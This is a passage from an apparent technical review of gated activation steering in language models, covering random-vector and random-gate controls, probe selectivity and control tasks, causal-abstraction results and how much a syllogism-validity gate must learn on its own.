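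Their results also show the effect of changing the steering while keeping the gate, because the probes don't depend on the steering method. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, difference-of-means steering behind the gate reduced toxicity to 8.6%. A method that pushes activations across a classifier's boundary reduced it to 11.8%, and one trained to make toxic activations resemble non-toxic ones reduced it to 4.0%. In the 7B model, difference-of-means steering did best of the three. The choice of steering mattered, though none of the alternatives was a random direction.

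A bad gate does little harm in this design. As Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out, DSAS with a random classifier falls back to ordinary steering. A probe that has learned nothing outputs about 0.5 everywhere, so it halves the steering strength on every input, and doubling α would undo this. A gate that sets the sign from a predicted answer has no such fallback, because random predictions make the sign of the steering random.

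### Random vectors without a gate

Studies of ungated steering have developed better versions of the random-direction control. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested difference-of-means steering on seven behaviours in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. He chose layers and strengths on validation data, subject to a limit on lost accuracy in general tests, and froze the resulting 109 settings before the final evaluation. He then compared each vector with 20 substitutes of each of three kinds:

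- random vectors of the same length;
- label-shuffled vectors, for which a coin toss decided which answer in each training pair counted as positive;
- disruption-matched vectors, which were random but scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did.

The real vectors changed the probability of the target answer by 0.124 in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). Average effects for the three kinds of substitute vector ranged from −0.011 to 0.014 across the four models. No gate was involved, so these differences must come from the vectors.

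However, the averages understate how large an effect a single substitute can have, because a shuffled vector and its exact opposite are equally likely and their effects roughly cancel. Raj also reports how often the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its substitutes. With only 20 substitutes, that roughly means beating the best one. The real vector did this in about 96% of the settings against vectors of the same length, 84% against disruption-matched vectors, and 72% against shuffled ones.

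Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain in *SteerCheck* that shuffled vectors are such strong competitors because shuffling often produces a weaker copy of the original direction instead of an unrelated one. They built 320 shuffled versions of a vector that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. About a quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, because the pairs in the training data mostly differed along the same line and the coin tosses didn't balance exactly. The real vector shifted the preference between answers by 4.23 on a logit scale. Only four shuffled vectors did better, and all four had a similarity above 0.80.

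Fully random vectors have the opposite weakness, because they are almost perpendicular to the real one. Even so, when Luo and colleagues scaled 320 of them to disturb neutral text as much as the real vector did, one in twenty had an effect of at least 2.35, more than half the real effect. Matching the vectors by length would have been less fair, because a vector of a given length can disturb a model a lot in one direction and barely at all in another.

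One random vector is too few for a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards and away from a category labelled "social", with a single random vector as the control. At the two highest strengths, the random vector lowered the share of social outputs by 6.6 and 7.8 points. The real vector moved the share by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, but a smaller effect would have been hard to distinguish from the random vector's.

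Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" without a gate. Their steering vectors raised abstention on uncertain errors by 18 to 44 points, while random directions with the same effect on neutral text raised it by only 1 to 9 points.

### A clean test for an answer-reading gate

*Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) compares its steering direction with a random one. The models are small and solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes by updating their activations over many steps. If a model is still uncertain about some cell after a set number of steps, the gate opens and the steering pushes apart the activations of cells for which the model predicts different contents. With the same gate rule and starting step, the real direction beat a random one of equal length by 8.3, 11.1 and 4.1 points in three comparisons.

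This gate uses the model's uncertainty and has no access to the solution, so the result is weak evidence about gates that predict the answer. The real direction also has an advantage over a fixed steering vector, because it is recomputed at each step from the model's current guesses and carries information about them.

For an answer-reading gate, the experimenter would first save the gate's predictions from an unsteered run and use them in every condition. The gate's information would then be the same for every vector, even if steering at one layer changed the output of a probe at a later layer. The experiment should include many random vectors, all scaled to disturb neutral text equally. In a second version, the experimenter should choose each random vector's sign and strength on the same labelled examples used to tune the real one.

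The most informative substitute would be a vector that shifts the model's answer word but is unrelated to the task. For the spam gate, one could take yes/no questions about geography and subtract the average activation before "no" from the average before "yes". If this vector also raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, the original vector would not have needed to encode anything about spam. A further comparison could add a constant to the output scores instead of using a vector.

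The error-copy rate is a better measure here than total accuracy. When the gate is right, any sufficiently strong push towards its prediction succeeds, so the vectors differ mainly in what happens when the gate is wrong. A vector that helped the model use its own knowledge should have a lower error-copy rate than a substitute with the same steering efficiency. Detecting this difference takes a lot of data, because a gate with 90% accuracy makes only 100 mistakes on 1,000 inputs. If the model avoided copying 30 of those mistakes with the real vector and 20 with the substitute, the difference would be about 1.6 standard errors, treating the two results as independent. With 3,000 inputs and the same rates, it would be about 2.8.

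No published study appears to have changed the steering direction while keeping an answer-reading gate. Maraia and colleagues used the same validity probe for three kinds of steering, but trained all three on labelled syllogisms. Hasanov and colleagues found that randomly chosen features helped much less than the real ones. This suggests that the direction mattered, though the random features may have had too little influence on the answer letter.

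## Experiments that change the gate and keep the steering

The opposite experiment keeps the steering vector and replaces the gate. If a gate that ignores the input works as well as the real one, the real gate's predictions contribute nothing. If the replacement works less well, the predictions matter, but the drop in performance alone doesn't show why.

### Five substitutes for a gate

The table uses the 100 messages from the spam example. The unsteered model gets 60 right, the spam gate gets 90 right, and the model always gives the answer it is pushed toward. In the middle column, the gate either pushes the model to "yes" or leaves it unsteered. In the last column, the gate pushes it to "yes" or "no".

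| Gate | "Yes" or leave alone | "Yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Real gate | 75 | 90 |
| Always on (every message pushed to "yes") | 50 | 50 |
| Random, firing on half the messages | 55 | 50 |
| Real predictions, shuffled across messages | 55 | 50 |
| Real predictions, inverted | 35 | 10 |
| True labels | 80 | 100 |

An always-on gate turns the method back into static steering. Because it steers more often than the real gate, a worse result may come from too much steering rather than from steering in the wrong places. Methods with several gates also need a test that removes all of them together. In Kamiya and colleagues' maze and Sudoku solvers, removing both the waiting period and the uncertainty gate cut one model's maze accuracy from 78.8% to 30.0%, a much larger drop than removing either one alone.

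A matched random gate is a control that fires at random, as often as the real gate, so the amount of steering stays the same and only its placement changes. *Precision on Demand* (2026), a study of gates that switch a model to more precise arithmetic, shows that a gate firing at random on 10% of steps catches, on average, 10% of the steps that matter.

Shuffling gives each input the prediction that the gate made for a different input. Unlike a random on/off gate, it preserves graded steering strengths. A finer version shuffles only among inputs with the same correct answer, which leaves gate accuracy unchanged. If a graded gate works equally well after this finer shuffle, it contributed only the label.

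Inverting the gate's predictions shows how closely the model's output follows the gate. A score of 10 with an inverted 90% gate means the model gives the gate's answer almost every time.

Gating with the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions gives an upper bound on what a better gate could achieve with the same vector. A high score is not evidence for the method, because the experimenter supplies the answers, but a low score is more informative because it means steering fails to turn even correct predictions into correct outputs.

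Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) measured such a bound in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*. They steered two models of 8 billion parameters on yes/no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness, where the correct answer is the one that matches the trait. For each question, an exhaustive search tried every set of three layers out of 32 and kept the set that most increased the probability of the correct answer. The search never turned a right answer into a wrong one, as expected, since it rejected layers with that effect. On 206 questions the model leaned strongly toward the wrong answer, and 155 of these stayed wrong under every method tested, including the exhaustive search.

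They also steered questions with the layers that worked best for another question of the same sign, which is close to shuffling among inputs with the same answer. A question's own layers did better for every trait in both models. This result was also almost inevitable, because the search had already picked those layers as the best for that question.

In the usable version of Nelwan and Wicaksono's method, a small network predicts good layers from an embedding of the question. On questions where the model wasn't already nearly certain of the correct answer, it recovered 93% of the search's gain in one model and 65% in the other. A classifier trained on the same embedding helps decide how many layers to steer. It predicts the correct answer on all but 3.4% of questions. Nelwan and Wicaksono note that the choice of layers affects the direction of the push for a given question. Much of the layer-picking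 network's success may therefore come from the same information about the answer.

### A probe that suspends steering

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) compared a gate with a matched random gate. Reasoning models often interrupt their long solutions with checks that begin with words like "Wait". Vitenko built a vector that discourages these checks and added it at paragraph breaks. In Qwen3-1.7B, it shortened answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. Accuracy fell more on harder problems, perhaps because steering removed checks that the model needed.

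A gate could prevent this by suspending the steering just before a useful check. To find useful checks, Vitenko stopped the unsteered model before and after each of 43,539 checks and made it answer immediately. Only 1.8% were useful, turning a wrong answer into a right one. Another 41% were redundant because the answer was already right and stayed right, and 56% left a wrong answer wrong. Vitenko then trained a linear probe to predict at each paragraph break whether a useful check came next, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84.

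The probe gate suspended steering for four breaks whenever the probe's score exceeded a threshold that 10% of breaks in unsteered text exceed. The random gate also suspended steering for four breaks at a time, and both gates left about 28% of breaks unsteered. On 400 hard problems, accuracy was 86.75% with the probe gate and 87.75% with the random gate, a difference that could be chance (95% interval −2.7 to +0.6 points). The probe gate saved 20.1% of tokens, compared with 29.5% for the random gate. Vitenko counted the checks in a sample of 200 answers for each condition.

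| | Useful checks per answer | Redundant checks per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.735 | 21.1 |
| Steering at every break | 0.115 | 1.3 |
| Random skipping | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Probe gate | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The probe gate kept twice as many useful checks as random skipping, but 2.6 times as many redundant ones. Vitenko attributes this to the rarity of useful checks, which follow only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks. On unsteered text, the gate caught 37% of those breaks, while random firing would catch 10%. But only about one firing in 50 came before a useful check, and the others often let a run of redundant checks continue.

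The probe may still have been somewhat selective. The random gate matched the probe's firing rate, but not the number of checks the probe let through. The probe let through 7.6 redundant checks and 0.48 useful ones. A random gate that skipped more breaks, enough to let through the same number of redundant checks, would keep about 0.37 useful ones, based on linear interpolation between random skipping and no steering.

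The additional useful checks did not raise accuracy, apparently because the model usually reached the right answer without them. Steering at every break removed 0.62 useful checks per answer, but on a similar set of 400 hard problems it lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. Even a perfect gate could therefore have recovered only about three points, and the label that Vitenko trained the probe to predict was only weakly related to the final score.

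### Choosing which tokens to steer

In another test against random gates, informed gates clearly did better. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, kept the share of steered tokens fixed and varied only which ones were steered. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to write less toxic, more fearful or sadder text, and separate classifiers scored the results.

Their simpler gate, CFP, measures how far each activation already points in the wanted direction and steers the tokens that score lowest. The other, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It steers each token with probability

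p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where e is the current token's shortfall from a target level and ē is a running average over roughly the last five tokens. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how strongly the gate reacts to each, and p₀ is adjusted until the gate fires on the intended share of tokens.

When they steered the smallest shares of tokens, both gates changed the text two to three times as much as random gates that steered equally many tokens. Gates that steered where the model was uncertain about the next token did no better than the random ones, so a gate that reads the activations or outputs also has to read the right property. In a separate test with half of the tokens steered, CLABS reduced Gemma's toxicity score by 0.24, a version of CLABS that reacted only to the current token reduced it by 0.21, and a random gate reduced it by 0.12.

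Steering the tokens CLABS chose also raised perplexity less than steering random ones. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma away from toxicity as it answered ordinary instructions. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 23.9 when CLABS chose half the tokens to steer, 30.2 when the random gate chose half, and 41.2 with steering at every token.

After each push, Eshraghi and colleagues limit the activation's component along the vector to between 0 and 40, which favours the informed gates. In Gemma, where the pushes had a size of 30 to 35, this limit can cancel much of a push on a token that is already close to the target. A random gate applies a larger share of its pushes to such tokens. Some of the informed gates' advantage may therefore come from the limit rather than from any greater sensitivity of the tokens that CFP and CLABS select.

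These results conflict less with Vitenko's than they seem to. The differences between gates shrank as Eshraghi and colleagues steered more tokens, and Vitenko's gates left the steering on at about 72% of paragraph breaks, so the choice of where to steer could make less difference. CFP's task is also easier than that of Vitenko's probe. CFP has to find the least aligned tokens, which always exist and can be identified directly from the activations, whereas the probe has to predict a useful check, which follows only one break in 200. Alignment with "sad" text is also closely related to what a sadness classifier scores, while useful checks turned out to matter little for accuracy.

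CFP and CLABS use the same target for every input, and neither reads an answer. Their gates' decisions contain no text that a classifier could score. Both outperform random gates, which is good evidence that choosing where to steer can help even when the gate does not solve the task.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A gate can also prevent steering on inputs that the steering was not meant for. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, fitted their method, COBRAS, to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. COBRAS moves activations towards those of true answers and away from those of false ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of answers that two judge models rated both truthful and informative from 43.0% to 68.1%. But it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 48.7% to 1.3%.

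They then added a kNN gate. It stores the activations of false answers and measures ρ, the angular distance from a new prompt's activation to its 32nd nearest stored neighbour. The gate multiplies the steering strength by

g = 1 / (1 + (ρ/ρ_ref)²⁰⁰)

so steering has almost its full strength when ρ is well below the reference distance ρ_ref and practically none when ρ is well above it. Dalili and colleagues tested the same gate with three other methods: difference-of-means steering (CAA) and two, ODESteer and SphericalSteer, that adapt the push to each activation. The table gives percentages without and then with the gate. The TruthfulQA column is the share of truthful and informative answers, and the other two columns are accuracy.

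| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| CAA | 61.0 → 58.6 | 15.8 → 48.9 | 59.8 → 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 → 58.2 | 20.4 → 49.5 | 60.4 → 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 → 61.7 | 1.0 → 47.3 | 45.5 → 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 → 63.6 | 1.3 → 47.7 | 48.5 → 61.6 |

Like K-CAST, this gate uses a nearest-neighbour search, but it doesn't predict the answer. All its stored examples come from false answers, so there are no labels to vote on, and the gate uses only their distance from the prompt. A small distance means the prompt resembles the steering data, whatever its correct answer is. On GSM8K and MMLU, the gate can't solve the mathematics problems itself, but it restores roughly the unsteered model's accuracy by switching the steering off.

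The gate thus adds protection on other tasks but lowers TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. It is uncertain how well it would work on less obvious cases. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts began with five worked examples and the TruthfulQA prompts had none, so the gate may partly be detecting the format. Results from a related gate, which measures closeness to both true and false answers, suggest that the format matters. That gate let through only 7.3% of the steering strength on GSM8K and none on MMLU, but 30.5% on TriviaQA and 49.9% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions that use the same instruction as TruthfulQA.

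The kNN gate is also very sensitive to its threshold. Dalili and colleagues set ρ_ref so that 98% of the stored activations are within that distance of their own 32nd neighbour. In a separate run with Llama, raising this percentage to 99.5% increased the TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2%, but reduced GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. Lowering it to 90% reduced the TruthfulQA score to 44.7%, hardly better than without steering. The exponent of 200 makes the gate almost a switch, which lets through 88% of the steering at a distance 1% below ρ_ref and only 12% at 1% above.

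The gate has only a narrow margin for separating the two tasks. Half of the TruthfulQA prompts lie beyond the 96th percentile of the stored distances, and the median GSM8K prompt is at about the 99th. Dalili and colleagues attribute this to the stored activations coming from questions with their answers, whereas the gate uses the prompt alone. The same setting also doesn't suit every model. In Mistral 7B, a setting of 98% gave a TruthfulQA score of only 42.7%, while 99.5% gave 59.5% and left GSM8K accuracy at about 36%.

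The related gate takes its threshold from prompts without answers and changes more gradually. Over the range of settings tested in Llama, GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.6%.

### Why a random gate fails on either reading

A drop in score under random gating proves little, and the same gate is an example. At one setting, it let through 85.1% of the steering strength on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on GSM8K, an average of 46%. A gate that switched full steering on for a random 46% of prompts would score about 54% on TruthfulQA and 27% on GSM8K, estimated by averaging the steered and unsteered results. The real gate scored 63.6% and 49.5%, so randomising it would lower both scores substantially, even though its predictions contain no answers.

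With an answer-reading gate, a drop is even easier to predict. If a coin toss replaces the gate on a yes/no task, gate accuracy is one half, and the accuracy formula becomes

A_s = (1 + e − c)/2

If the method is only a classifier, the output always follows the gate, so e and c are both 1, and replacing a 90% gate with a coin toss lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%. If steering instead helps the model use an answer it already represents, the model may sometimes answer correctly even when steered the wrong way. With e at 0.98 and c at 0.6, the same replacement lowers accuracy from 92% to 69%, assuming these rates stay the same. Accuracy falls sharply under both readings because the vector has to push in the right direction, and only the gate sets that direction.

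Replacing one trained gate with another, such as CAST with K-CAST, also doesn't distinguish the two readings, because a better predictor should give a better score on either one. The size of the drop doesn't distinguish them either, because weaker steering leaves more weight on the model's own answer and so produces a smaller drop in any weighted vote.

Deliberately wrong labels would be more informative. If every input gets the opposite of its true label, steered accuracy equals 1 − c, and 1,000 inputs provide 1,000 wrong predictions instead of the 100 that a 90% accurate gate would make. A run with the true labels gives e. In a weighted vote, a push towards the wrong answer can't correct a mistake, so the steered model can be right only where the unsteered model was already right. Right answers on other inputs would mean that steering doesn't act like a weighted vote, or that the vector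 pushes some inputs away from the intended answer. The experiment measures error-copying on average inputs. The inputs that a real gate gets wrong may be harder for the model too, in which case the model would copy a larger share of the gate's mistakes than it does in this experiment.

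## Whether the answer was in the model or learned by the gate

A gate that predicts the answer correctly 95% of the time may be reading an answer that the model has already worked out. Or the activation may hold only information about the problem, such as its words and their order, and the gate may have learned from its labelled examples how to derive the answer from it. The gate's accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, steering can't be drawing on the model's own knowledge of the answer, because that knowledge came from the labels.

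### Control tasks

Researchers who use probes to study language models faced this problem before gated steering existed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggested training the same kind of probe on a second task with random labels, which the model can't have learned. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe reads the activation for a word and chooses its category, such as noun or adjective, from 45 options. For the control task, they drew one category at random for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can only get these labels right by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

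selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one gate is 95% accurate on the real task and 91% accurate on its control task, while another scores 93% and 58%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 4 points for the first gate and 35 for the second. The first gate can learn almost any set of labels, so its 95% accuracy is little evidence about the model. The second gate is slightly less accurate, but its accuracy is much better evidence that the answer is easy to read from the activations.

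Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network with one hidden layer. For comparison, they also passed ELMo's initial word vectors through a network with random weights. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
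| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Random network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Neural network | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network | ELMo, layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | Random network | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

The real-task scores differ by at most one point, even between ELMo and the random network, but the selectivities range from 1.6 to 31.4. Much of the neural network's capacity was also unnecessary. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on layer 1 by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6.

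The difference between ELMo's layers also matters for steering. Layer 1 gives the more accurate linear probe, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this probe relies more on recognising individual words. Valentino and colleagues trained probes for validity at every layer and used the peak in accuracy to choose where to steer. They report no control task, so the peak may show where validity is easiest to read or only where a probe can best distinguish one kind of argument from another.

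*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its own probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective of the probes compared. Memorising a label for each word is easier if the activations make the words easy to tell apart, so a high control score partly reflects the model.

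A good control also has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether inserting an activation from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes outscored these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used information besides position.

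### Untrained models, plain text and new kinds of problem

Another baseline is to train the gate on a model with random weights. This model has learned nothing about spam or logic, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. If the gate is nearly as accurate on this model, its accuracy on the trained model is not evidence of anything the trained model learned. The comparison is most useful when the gate is trained on few labels. Hewitt and Liang describe a study by Zhang and Bowman in which probes reached almost the same tagging accuracy on trained and untrained networks, but were clearly more accurate on the trained networks when given less training data.

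One can also train an ordinary classifier directly on the text, without the language model, using the same labelled examples as the gate. If the classifier matches the gate, the task can be learned without the model. If it does worse, the model provides something useful, but this may be much less than a solution to the task, such as a representation that makes grammar easier to detect.

A stricter check is to test the gate on a kind of problem absent from its training set. For example, one could train a spam gate on lottery scams and test it on fake parcel notices. A gate that had memorised words like "jackpot" would fail.

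Failure on new problems is harder to interpret than success, because a model may represent the same concept in somewhat different directions in different contexts. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) relates the alignment of these directions to the error a linear probe makes when it is trained in one context and applied in another. In realistic networks, the alignment often levelled off well short of perfect. A probe trained on old problems could therefore miss the answer on new ones even if the model represents it.

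### How little a syllogism gate has to learn

Whether a syllogism is valid depends only on its form. Each of its three sentences has one of four shapes: "all A are B", "no A are B", "some A are B" or "some A are not B". That gives 64 combinations. The two nouns in each sentence can appear in either order, so there are 64 × 8 = 512 possible forms. The appendix to Valentino and colleagues' paper lists 27 pairs of premises and the conclusions that follow from each, which makes 48 valid forms in total. These are the 24 valid forms of traditional logic, each counted twice because the premises can come in either order.

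A program with this list would correctly classify every syllogism in standard wording, with no language model and no training. If we ignore the order of the premises, the list picks out 24 valid forms from 256, which takes at most 115 bits of information. The 2,400 labels in Valentino and colleagues' training set could carry about 20 times as much.

A gate could even do well without using the positions of the nouns. No syllogism is valid if both premises are negative, or if both begin with "some". A valid conclusion is negative exactly when one of the premises is, and it begins with "some" whenever a premise does. A gate that applied these rules would accept all 48 valid forms and reject 416 of the 464 invalid ones. It would be right about 95% of the time on a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid problems, if the invalid ones were drawn evenly from all invalid forms.

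The actual datasets may be harder than that, since both invalid examples that Valentino and colleagues print use "all" in each of their three sentences, and the rules would wrongly accept them. But a gate with around 95% accuracy could still be combining a few words like "no" and "some" with partial information about word order, which is far less than the model would need to reason about the argument.

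Even a linear gate could learn the answer itself. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labeling of d + 1 points in general position. If the activations for each form cluster tightly around their own average, there are at most 512 clusters in a space of several thousand dimensions. A linear probe could then learn to label any set of forms "valid", including a random one.

One could test this with a control task, labelling each form valid or invalid at random and training the gate to predict the labels. If the gate learned these labels almost as well as the real ones, that would show it can memorise a label for each form. It might still have used a representation of validity for the real task, but its accuracy would no longer be evidence of one. Shuffling labels among problems of the same form wouldn't help, because they all have the same label. Only testing the gate on forms it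 has never seen can show whether it judges validity or just recognises forms.

### Shared forms in the steering studies

The published tests probably did not keep any form out of training. Valentino and colleagues spread their test problems equally across the forms and balanced their training problems across combinations of validity and plausibility. Neither they nor Maraia and colleagues mention holding out a form, and an ordinary random split would put every common form in both the training and test sets.

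This matters most for the kNN vote in K-CAST. If half of the 2,400 training problems are valid and evenly spread over the 24 traditional forms, the store contains about 50 problems of each form, so a new problem will have dozens of stored counterparts with the same form and different nouns. If similar forms produce similar activations, the vote can look up the correct answer even if the model never computed whether the problem is valid.

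K-CAST's advantage over CAST fits this explanation, because kNN can use many small clusters. If validity had a single, prominent direction, CAST's two averages might have been enough. But CAST's comparison of angles is crude, and the linear probes of Maraia and colleagues worked well in other models, so the evidence for a lookup is weak.

According to the paper's appendix, each of those linear probes takes the concatenated activations of three to seven layers as input, so it has many weights, about 11,000 for Qwen and 29,000 for Mistral. The main text describes averaging the activations over all tokens, but the appendix refers to the last token. Averaging would make it particularly easy to detect how many times "no" or "some" appears.

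The rewording test by Maraia and colleagues kept the logical forms the same, so it can't rule out a lookup table of forms. Valentino and colleagues tested rewording only with static steering, and they changed only the instructions around the syllogism.

The best evidence that the answer was in the model comes from other languages, where the English-trained probes of Maraia and colleagues still worked fairly well. A classifier trained on English words could hardly classify syllogisms in Telugu or Chinese, so the models must represent something relevant in a similar way across languages. That could be validity itself, but it could also be the meanings of "all", "no" and "some" and the roles of the nouns, which the probes had learned to combine to determine validity.

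### Solving the same task from the text

*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a method that doesn't use steering, entered in a public competition on judging syllogisms regardless of their content. The method rewrites each syllogism in terms of its structure and parses it with fixed rules. The paper reports strong accuracy and a much smaller content effect, and presents the method as a competitive alternative to fine-tuning and to activation interventions such as K-CAST.

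*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) uses Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, to translate the sentences into logical formulas, and a theorem prover to decide whether the conclusion follows. The model showed limited ability and a large content effect when it judged syllogisms on its own, but it was useful as a translator. Models of that size weren't good enough for the multilingual problems.

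So a validity classifier is easy to build for English syllogisms in standard wording. High gate accuracy on such problems is weak evidence that the language model can reason, because the hard part of a realistic problem is recovering the logical structure from free text.

Not every text-based system did well. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) trained small language models on a mixture of ordinary and logical notation, and its best model had a content score of only 27.80%. That model may still have been accurate, because the UFAL-CUNI paper found that the competition's main ranking metric is so sensitive on a small sample that it can heavily penalise systems with high accuracy and a small content effect.

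### When any network fits any algorithm

A theorem about a related method, causal abstraction, shows how severe this problem can be. Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm first determines whether the first-named or second-named person is giving, then picks the other. To test whether a model does this, researchers run the model on two sentences and replace the part of the first sentence's activation that supposedly records who is giving with the same part of the second's. The swap counts as a success if the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

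The relevant part is rarely a single number in the activation. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates. They swap one or more coordinates and map the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

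- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because different inputs have different activations, an activation identifies its input. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each input its own number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, which is enough to compute any variable of the algorithm.

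Swapping a coordinate creates a mixture that no real input produces. The proof is therefore free to define the reverse map so that it sends each mixture to an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists, and a technical argument shows that there are enough of them to keep the map reversible. The map therefore works like an enormous answer table, and the network contributes little more than a way to identify inputs and produce outputs.

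The experiments go beyond the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched within both pairs or within neither. When the map was a flexible neural network, over 80% of swaps succeeded on an untrained network in the best of five runs. On the sentences about giving, the maps were nearly perfect for untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models couldn't do this task even after training.

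The most obvious remedy is to restrict the map to linear functions. In the largest model, linear maps succeeded more often as training made the model more accurate, roughly in proportion, whereas an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, so a linear map may not miss much. Sutter and colleagues find the linear restriction intuitively appealing but can't justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes succeeded more often than the model itself, which implies that even these maps may "learn the task".

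The other remedy is to test on new cases. The theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the maps often failed.

Gated steering resembles this method, since a trained component takes the activation as input and an intervention then forces an output. But the theorem doesn't apply to a linear gate, which outputs one weighted sum and can't rearrange activations arbitrarily. A kNN gate is closer to an unrestricted map because its boundaries are more flexible.

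### Linear maps can also mislead

A linear restriction doesn't remove the problem entirely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join one direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. If h is the activation for the first input and s the activation for the second, swapping one coordinate of a linear map amounts to

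h′ = h + (r·(s − h)) q

where r is the vector that reads the feature and q is the vector that writes it. With a rotation, r and q are the same. A general linear map lets them differ, as long as r·q = 1. This is very similar to gated steering, with r as the probe and q as the steering vector.

To show that this happens in practice, they invented a false rule of English in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, yet a trained linear map could control the verb by swapping in the gender of another subject. The model had a direction for gender and a direction for singular and plural verbs, and the map connected them.

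In a second example, which looked more plausible, Llama 3.1 8B might store a "carry the one" signal when it adds 27 and 64. A map slightly more flexible than a rotation could swap this supposed signal and change the answer from 91 to 81. But the model hardly needed the two dimensions that the map used. Deleting them lowered its accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The researchers caution that language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

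They also plotted which output the model gave at each point in the map's two dimensions. For the false gender rule, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For the real rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. The same plot could help with an answer-reading gate. If activations for valid and invalid arguments were clearly separate but both lay in the region where the model outputs "valid", the gate would be detecting a difference that the model wasn't using to answer.

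### What would favour the model

A linear gate could still provide good evidence that the model represents the answer. It would be most convincing if it needed few labelled examples, failed on an untrained model and worked on new forms. A training set of 50 problems, half of them valid, would contain each of the 24 valid forms about once, which is hardly enough for the gate to memorise them. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes needed fewer examples to learn real categories than random ones.

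The new forms need careful selection. Holding out one form is a weak test if the training set still contains the same argument with its premises reversed, or if the wording alone is enough to predict validity. For example, "no A are B; some B are C; therefore some C are not A" stays valid whatever the order of the nouns within each premise, so a gate trained on three of the four versions could classify the fourth correctly from its wording.

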